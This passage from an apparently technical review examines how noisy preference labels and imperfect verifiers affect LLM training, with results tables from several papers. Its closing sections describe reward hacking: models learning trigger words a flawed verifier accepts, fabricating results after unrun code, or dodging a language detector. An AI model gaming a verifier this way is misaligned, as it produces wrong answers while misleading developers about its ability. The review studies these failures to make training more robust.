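*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the Bradley-Terry formula instead. Its loss measures how well the policy, or a reward model, predicts the recorded choices after accounting for flips. If the recorded choices favour an answer 65% of the time and the flip rate is 25%, training recovers the original 80% preference and the 1.39-point lead.

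Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss, apart from a constant, and rejected it because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because with the right flip rate and enough data, the loss still has its minimum at the true preferences.

Wang and colleagues compared several losses on dialogue (HH) and summarization (TL;DR) datasets, randomly flipping some preference labels in addition to the noise already present. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, judged by GPT-5, in which the trained Llama-3.2-3B beat its starting model.

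| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% added | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.1 |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 88.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 90.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.2 |

Both corrections preserved most of the benefit of training with 40% added flips. Their large advantage on TL;DR without added flips is harder to interpret. It might come from correcting natural noise, but IPO, a loss that trains toward a fixed margin on every pair and doesn't account for a flip rate, reached 86.5 there. Ordinary DPO may just have been a weak baseline on that task.

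The true flip rate is usually unknown, and Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm if the true preference in every pair is certain, so that any dissent is an error. Where people differ in taste, an overestimate can erase the minority's preference. In the earlier example of a pair with an 80% preference, 65% of the recorded choices favour the first answer. If developers set the flip rate to 35% instead of 25%, flips alone would account for all the dissent, and training would increase the first answer's lead without limit.

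A third approach keeps the loss unchanged and gives less weight to comparisons whose labels look wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) sets the weights with a small network, trained to keep the policy's preference between two answers stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. With 20% of the labels flipped in a summarization task, correct pairs got an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped in a dialogue task, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct pairs from flipped ones at the noise level where developers would most need them to.

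When the researchers added noise to test these three methods, they flipped labels at random. Wang and colleagues' theory also covers flip rates that vary from pair to pair, but only if the rate stays below one half for every pair. Qu and colleagues' theory allows for varying rates too, but their consistency check would probably miss a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because a policy that prefers longer answers will usually still prefer them when the prompt is reworded.

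### Errors that raters share

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula but overrate an answer by half a point for every extra 100 words. A short answer is truly one point better than one that is 300 words longer. The raters add 1.5 points to the longer answer, which puts it half a point ahead, so each rater picks the better answer only 38% of the time.

Hiring more raters and taking a majority vote would normally correct for unreliable raters. The table compares these raters with a group whose members share no habit and are each right 70% of the time.

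| Number of raters | Majority is right, no shared habit | Majority is right, shared habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 38% |
| 5 | 84% | 28% |
| 25 | 98% | 10% |

Independent errors favor different answers, so they cancel out as the group grows. Because every rater shares the preference for length, adding raters only makes the wrong verdict more certain. Agreement would also rise if the developers measured it between one panel of 25 raters and another.

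A reward model trained on these choices learns to score answers by true quality plus half a point per 100 words. As with the unchecked citations, its accuracy on new pairs won't reveal the error. A policy trained on its scores will tend to write longer answers, and more so under stronger optimization.

Recruiting a more varied group of raters reduces some biases more than others. If raters state an opinion in the prompt and favour whichever answer agrees with it, a balance of opinions in the group would cancel out any lean towards one side of an argument. But every rater would still be rewarding agreement, so the reward model would learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the person asking.

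Length is easy to measure, so developers could estimate how strongly it affects people's choices and subtract the effect. But they can't tell from the choices alone how much to subtract, because a longer answer is sometimes better because of its length. They need other evidence, such as a check of whether the extra text is accurate or whether readers learn anything from it.

Methods for errors that depend on the input don't remove this need. Pan and colleagues use a method that finds texts with similar meanings, compares their recorded ratings with the reward model's current scores, and leaves out a set share of the ratings, those that fit worst. They tested it on the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, flipping some of the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 0.083 and the new method 0.063. On PKU-SafeRLHF,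 the figures were 0.089 and 0.057. The best of 15 earlier methods came close, at 0.066 on HelpSteer and 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The method assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours better than wrong ones do, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. Raters who overrate long answers produce such a pattern. Their inflated ratings of long answers with similar content would agree with one another, and the method might discard the few accurate ratings as outliers.

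### How accurate a model of human choice must be

To infer what people value from what they choose, a learner has to assume something about how values lead to choices. The Bradley-Terry model is one such assumption, and people depart from it in many ways, including by overrating long answers.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of human behavior must be when it is used to infer rewards from people's actions, such as steering a spacecraft in a video game. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

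The first theorem is discouraging. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible human who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, yet whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. But nobody steers a spacecraft the way this human would, because the proof changes the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions and leaves almost identical actions unlikely.

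Their second theorem rules out such oddities by requiring the choice probabilities to respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, making an option more valuable must never turn people away from it. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model,

where c is larger when the choices depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. The requirement can fail even in a simple navigation problem. Still, in grid-based tasks and the Lunar Lander game, with simulated biases and with real human players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

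Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for a wrong model of human behavior to be harmless. Whatever their true reward, people must behave just as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. The learner will then infer that other reward, and its error is the distance between the two rewards.

The raters who favour length meet the first half of this condition, because they choose exactly as unbiased raters would if 100 extra words really made an answer half a point better. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to their choices therefore gives a reward that includes the length bonus, and that reward is nearly right only if the bonus is small compared with the other differences between answers.

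Other mistakes about people can cause larger errors. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of behaviour over time, even a tiny mistake about how heavily a person discounts the future can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more, measured as the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

This looks hard to reconcile with the bound in Hong and colleagues, but part of the conflict comes from how each paper measures distance. Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by 0.02 points, so people choose it 50.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the assumed probabilities can make B look better by 0.02 points. Hong and colleagues would count the true and inferred rewards as almost identical, because the scores differ by only a few hundredths. Skalse and Abate would count them as opposites, because they rescale rewards before comparing them so that only relative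 sizes matter.

A policy that maximizes the inferred reward would choose B every time, losing 0.02 points on each choice. The loss may be larger in other environments where developers use the policy. Hong and colleagues give no general bound on it, because in some environments a slight disagreement about rewards leads to a large difference in results.

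## Random errors in reinforcement learning rewards

For some tasks a program can check an output, so developers don't need a reward model to predict what people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model tries each mathematics or programming problem several times, and a verifier compares its answers with an answer key or runs its programs against tests. Verifiers make mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a verifier that compares text and might reject 1/e² − 1/6 because the same number appears in the key as (6 − e²)/6e². Rejecting a correct output is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive.

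In most experiments on reward errors, researchers flip verdicts at random. The chance of a flip is either the same for every output or depends only on whether the output is correct. Models often learn well from these rewards, and a little algebra shows why.

### How random flips rescale the reward

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. These are its true positive rate and false positive rate, and the difference between them, 0.7, is Youden's index J. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

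Let r be the reward an output deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward it actually gets is

false positive rate + J × r,

which is 0.2 for a wrong output and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for a correct one.

A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group average. If a share a of the outputs is correct, the average reward is the false positive rate plus J × a. Subtracting this from an output's expected reward leaves

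J × (r − a).

The false positive rate cancels out, leaving the true signal multiplied by J. The table shows this for a policy that is right 30% of the time.

| | Perfect verifier | Verifier with J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the group | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct output, relative to the average | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Wrong output, relative to the average | −0.30 | −0.21 |

On average, the noisy verifier pushes the policy in the right direction with 70% of the strength of an error-free one. J corresponds to the distance from the 50% threshold in two-class labelling, where a flip rate of h gives J = 1 − 2h.

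GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Flips usually increase that spread, which weakens the signal a little further, to 65% of its clean strength in this example. For a policy that is right 99% of the time, the signal falls to 23% of its clean strength, because a perfect verifier would give nearly all of the policy's outputs the same reward, so most of the spread comes from flips.

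### Whether noise changes only the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a theory of how training proceeds. If w is the share of wrong outputs to a prompt and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, they find that w changes at a rate of

−(step size) × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, wrong outputs gradually die out. When it is zero, the policy only drifts, and when it is negative, wrong outputs take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome.

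They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved about 13% of new problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
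| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The experiment clearly shows the threshold at J = 0. A slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a J of 0.7 preserved 5.8 of the 8.0 points that clean training added. The experiment provides much less evidence about the end point, because even the best run solved only a fifth of the problems when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

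False positives also do more harm than false negatives when the two verifiers have the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this with how quickly the last errors disappear, but their formulas for that late stage wrongly predict that the verifier without false negatives does better. At the model's starting accuracy, their equation does predict the result. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct outputs gives almost every output a reward of 0, so the spread of rewards is small, and dividing by it makes the signal about 2.3 times as strong as with the other verifier.

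The theory assumes that the flips are independent, the update steps are small, and the policy produces at least a few correct outputs before training. The last condition matters because the algorithm can only reinforce outputs it samples. The theory also leaves out any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Even on these assumptions, the effect on "rate" can be very large. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about 1/J times as many steps, so about twice as many when J is 0.5. But their equation gives a slowdown that grows as accuracy rises. The table applies the equation to the verifier with a J of 0.7 and a policy that starts at 30% accuracy.

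| Accuracy to reach | Steps needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times |
| 99.9% | 6.9 times |

If a system must almost never fail and its training budget is limited, learning too slowly has the same effect as converging to a worse result.

Noise can change the end point of training when developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started as. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that training with this penalty settles at a lower accuracy when the rewards are noisy, because noise weakens the reward signal relative to the penalty. In their formula, if a model starts at 30% accuracy and the penalty stops clean training at 54%, the same penalty stops training with the example verifier at 46%. With a weak penalty, both get close to 100%. Rad and colleagues find the same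 effect when they add the penalty to their model, so it is strictly true that noise leaves the end point unchanged only when there is no penalty.

### When verdicts flip together

Two verifiers with the same error rate can affect training differently if they make their mistakes in different places. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, sampling 16 programs per problem. They flipped 10% of the verdicts in four ways and scored the models on 90 other problems, mainly by the share of tests passed. The untrained model scored 48.7%.

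| What flips together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0% |
| All verdicts on all 16 programs | 89.1% |
| One test's verdicts on all 16 programs | 89.3% |
| All verdicts on one program | 86.4% |
| Each verdict separately | 85.4% |

Mistakes that flipped every verdict in a group did less harm than mistakes that flipped verdicts separately, and a second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern. Most of these settings had only one or two training runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. A plausible reason for the gaps is that whole-group flips reverse the ranking of programs in only one group in ten and leave the rest intact, whereas with separate flips only 19% of groups of 16 have no mistakes. Separate flips also do damage when all 16 programs are correct, because they penalize some of those programs. A whole-group flip gives all 16 the same wrong reward, so the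 algorithm makes no update.

Plesner and colleagues varied the rate of whole-group flips, with three to six runs at each setting. Each score below is the average of two evaluations late in training, and the last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Groups flipped | J | Score | Change from clean rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 89.0% | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
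| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 35.5% | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The losses look small at flip rates up to 20% or 30% and then grow quickly, but the intervals are consistent with a loss of nearly three points at 20%. The intervals also cover only variation between training runs and leave out uncertainty from the choice of the 90 test problems. At 50%, the runs varied very widely. The flips did not affect one part of the reward, a penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the models could still learn something about format.

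Lv, Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and reversed the reward for every output on a randomly chosen share of the questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Training collapsed when the share was 50%.

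Lv and colleagues chose to flip the rewards for whole questions because they expected separate flips to slow learning without much effect on the final result. The later coding experiments suggest otherwise, at least for a limited training budget. Lv and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly and did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards, so they limit their conclusion to models that already reason well.

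### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts independently of one another while training two very small models on grade-school mathematics, and accuracy fell by more. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% accuracy and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%. The table gives their accuracy with noisy rewards, before and after a correction.

| J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
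|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction applies Natarajan and colleagues' method for noisy labels to rewards. With the example verifier, an accepted output gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. On average, these corrected rewards equal the true rewards.

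In ordinary GRPO this correction does nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either used a variant that skips the division or estimated the noise-free standard deviation. With the second method and the example verifier's error rates, Qwen's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% that ordinary GRPO reached with clean rewards.

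When the error rates are the same on every prompt, the correction multiplies every difference from the group average by 1/J, which is equivalent to taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty. The large gains in the table therefore don't show that the method can distinguish good verdicts from bad ones. The larger steps and weaker penalty might also explain why the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on clean rewards, if the original steps were too small or the penalty too strong for that model. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction has a regularizing effect.

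They also trained with existing reward models instead of inserting errors themselves, and estimated the models' error rates from data. The correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics. In code, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, it added 1.5 points for one language model and 0.1 for the other.

These results also show that J alone doesn't predict how useful a real reward model will be. AceMath-7B-RM had an estimated J of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for another mathematics reward model. Yet without correction, both language models did worse with AceMath than with the other reward model, by 1.7 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Llama. This is probably because real mistakes depend on what an answer looks like, and the answers used to estimate the error rates differ from those the policy produces in training.

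A reward model's accuracy can still be a rough guide to how well the model trained with it performs. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. Outputs from the model trained with the 85% version beat those from the model trained with the 75% version by a net margin of only 4% of comparisons. The 65% version gave clearly worse results.

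### Gains from rewards that carry no information

If the rewards are unrelated to which outputs are correct, J is zero and the theory predicts no improvement. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched incorrect labels raised it by 24.6 points, according to a review of several such results by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu.

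In a related experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 stock phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. The model's accuracy peaked at 70.2%. Accuracy later fell because the model kept re-examining its own reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards that raised Qwen's mathematics scores frequently produced no gains for Llama3 or OLMo2, and they warn against testing training methods on a single model family. The rewards contained no mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model, the algorithm or the way of measuring. The gains from random rewards therefore do not show that the quality of the training signal hardly matters.

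Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a round of updates can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). A typical limit is 20%, so a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before its reward stops pushing it up. For a token with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits some of the increases for rare tokens and none for very common ones. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do. Rad and colleagues' theory leaves out this effect because it assumes steps small enough that clipping makes no difference.

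In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is to reason by writing code without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training on spurious rewards. Strengthening a tendency helps only if it leads to right answers, which could explain why other models did not benefit.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

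Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly made Qwen worse. They argue that this also rules out mathematical strength as the explanation, since a strong model should have benefited on new problems too.

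The arithmetic test is good evidence that random rewards do not teach new skills, but it doesn't refute the clipping account. Clipping explains how rewards without information can change a model, and contamination explains why the change raised scores on MATH-500. Both explanations could be true if clipping strengthens the model's recall of memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports such a link by identifying layers through which spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall.

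Researchers still disagree about how much each mechanism contributes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that its authors believe were absent from Qwen's earlier training, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. However, Qwen's earlier training could still have included the test problems.

Part of the gain may come from starting scores that were too low. Chandak and colleagues point out that several of these papers report lower starting scores than the same models achieve with standard prompts. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much better without the usual chat formatting, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. Lv and colleagues' starting score of 5% for Qwen-2.5-7B probably understates that model's ability too, so the climb from 5% to 72% with 40%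 flipped rewards is a poor measure of how much it learned. The gap of about four points between clean and noisy training is more informative.

### Answer keys that are wrong every time

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the incorrect labels from *Spurious Rewards*, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked as wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the program failed to recognize a valid answer written differently. Using GPT-5 Pro, manual checks and a second model as judge, Zhu and Kang found and removed about 2,500 correct answers (16.4% of the labels), leaving 12,769 that were wrong.

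The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the truly wrong labels than after training on correct ones. On problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, it scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. Training on the wrong labels still improved on the untrained model, but only about as much as a formatting reward for putting any answer in a box.

Random answer keys did far more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Random keys differ from random rewards because a random key rewards a correct answer only by luck and occasionally rewards a wrong one.

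The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five algorithms that should handle noise or training instability better, including one given the true error rate. None of them beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each with a query that should retrieve the answer. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters all scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

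These results seem hard to reconcile with the small losses from random flips. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of a rule-based verifier, which always scores the same output the same way. A wrong answer key therefore causes the same error each time the problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

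Errors that are redrawn each time a problem comes up can average out. By the evaluations late in training, each of Plesner and colleagues' problems had come up about 33 times. If 20% of the groups are flipped, a typical problem gets about 26 correct rounds of verdicts and seven reversed ones, and fewer than one problem in a thousand gets more reversed rounds than correct ones. At 40%, the rate at which the scores dropped sharply, about one problem in eight does. If the same 20% of problems had been reversed every time, about 75 of the 374 would have received only wrong verdicts.

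Lv and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish the two kinds of error. They had 57,000 training problems and report results for 150 steps of 128 problems each, which is less than one pass through the data. No problem needed to come up twice, so even a persistent error had little chance to recur.

An average J can hide the difference completely. Suppose that the keys are right for 80% of prompts and wrong for the other 20%, and the verifier compares answers with the keys perfectly. Where the key is right, J is 1. Where it is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, and suppose it accepts half of the wrong ones because they happen to match the key. J is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 on those prompts, and the average is

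0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7.

This is the same J as for the verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones at random.

| | Flips redrawn each time | Wrong keys on 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average J | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| J on 80% of the prompts | 0.7 | 1 |
| J on the other 20% | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Eventual accuracy on the training prompts, by Rad and colleagues' theory | 100% | 80% |

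On a prompt with a wrong key, the policy starts out giving the correct answer 30% of the time, the key's answer 35% of the time and other wrong answers 35% of the time. The average reward is 0.35. Correct answers score 0.35 below average and the key's answer scores 0.65 above it, so training steadily replaces correct answers with the key's. A growing share of the wrong answers match the key, and J on that prompt falls from −0.5 towards −1. Longer training therefore makes the policy more likely to give the key's wrong answer, whereas it helps the policy overcome redrawn flips.

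The theory treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model learns from all of them together. Correct keys on similar problems can outweigh a wrong one, so accuracy on new problems need not fall by 20 points. This probably explains why Zhu and Kang's model lost only 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys, which is well within the confidence interval for 10% random flips. At an error rate of 50%, wrong keys can be less harmful than random flips, because half of the prompts still have a perfect verifier, while the flips leave no information about correctness on any prompt.

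Wrong labels do more harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from the model itself, which matched them so easily that its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its outputs also became less varied, and it solved fewer problems than it had before training when allowed several attempts at each.

Errors in human-written keys may also follow patterns, as the bank clerk's do. Zhu and Kang attribute many of BIRD's errors to ambiguous questions, which annotators may misread in the same way. An audit that pools verdicts from all prompts could still yield a high average J, so developers would need to check the keys directly.

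## Reward errors that a model can learn to exploit

An error in an answer key rewards one wrong answer to one problem. Some verifiers accept a wrong output to any problem if the output has a certain feature. A model can learn to produce that feature on every problem, so the damage can be far greater than the verifier's initial error rate suggests.

The share of wrong labels in a classifier's training data is fixed, but a verifier's error rate can rise during training as the policy changes its outputs. In the earlier example of a policy that writes programs, 10% are correct, 2% are fakes that pass the tests, and the rest fail the tests. The verifier accepts 2 of every 90 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Suppose the verifier stays the same while training increases the shares of correct programs and fakes by the same factor, until no programs fail. The policy then writes 83% correct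 programs and 17% fakes. Every wrong program is now a fake that the verifier accepts, so the false positive rate has risen to 100% and Youden's index J has fallen from 0.98 to 0.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of this kind to a perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. Because they could compute every answer exactly, they could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

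They distinguish four outcomes. In ideal training, the verifier makes essentially no errors and accuracy climbs to a high level. In delayed training, accuracy reaches a similar level more slowly. On a plateau, accuracy rises but settles well below that level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
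|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
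| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo 16.2%. Qwen reached 53.3% before training when sampled at a lower temperature, so its plateaus represent only a modest gain in ability. "Delay" also understates the harm to OLMo when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers, since it finished 13.5 points below clean training. The difference between plateau and collapse is much clearer, and it also appeared in three repeated runs and in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model.

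Training with the verifier that accepted approximate answers plateaued because, by about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. When all four attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Rewarding the trigger word also rewarded the behaviour that usually came with it. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. When it was "python", they learned to write a short program, which was never run, and then make up a result. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for a sum that comes to 79.637.

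Egashira and colleagues measure this association by a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the outputs that contain the trigger and average the credit that a perfect verifier would give them:

C = average of (true reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem and gets 20 right. The average true reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct answer gets a credit of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. If a phrase appears in ten of the answers and four of those are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is (4 × 2 − 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.5. If all ten are wrong, its conditional advantage is −0.5. A verifier that accepts any answer containing the phrase would reward all ten answers in both cases. It would reinforce a style of answer that is right twice as often as average in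 the first case, and one that is always wrong in the second.

To test the idea, the researchers collected three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. They trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
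| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, even when fairly rare. When the advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. With "let me verify", it solved the problems without using the phrase and did nearly as well as with a perfect verifier.

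Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that may explain why frequency matters. They divide outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each kind, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that kind fastest, and let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. This share grows when

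(s_error − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_error − s_correct|² > 0.

The product before the plus sign is negative if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes the accepted errors less likely. The term after the plus sign is never negative, and it grows with q. A trigger that conflicts with correct answers can therefore die out if it starts rare but take over if it starts common. In one of the paper's simulations, accuracy rose when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. The theory assumes plain gradient ascent and a verifier that never rejects a correct output, so it only approximately describes the arithmetic experiments.

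Conditional advantage and frequency are useful guides, but they are not enough to show that a verifier is safe. "Rare" here still means about one output in twenty, and single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases. Egashira and colleagues report that training can collapse even when the initial false positive rate is very low. The same verifier can be harmless for one model and ruin training for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it, but its plateau with "Certainly" was much lower than the base model's.

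### Why false negatives usually do less harm

If a verifier's only mistakes are false negatives, every output that earns a reward is correct. The policy with the highest reward still solves the task, in whatever form the verifier accepts. If the verifier also makes false positives, a policy can earn full reward without solving the task.

The models in the arithmetic experiment learned to avoid false negatives. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, they stopped using that format and finished within half a point of clean training. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the detection program. Both models' arithmetic accuracy then recovered after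 a longer delay, but they had learned habits that a developer would be unlikely to want.

If a verifier rejects every answer in one subject area, including the correct ones, the model gets no training signal there and can't learn to overcome the false negatives. Milder false negatives can also do lasting harm. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied widely used programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules. Over 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more as the models being tested grew stronger. Asking a small language model to reconsider the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap.

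### Fewer errors can be worse, and unreliable errors can be harmless

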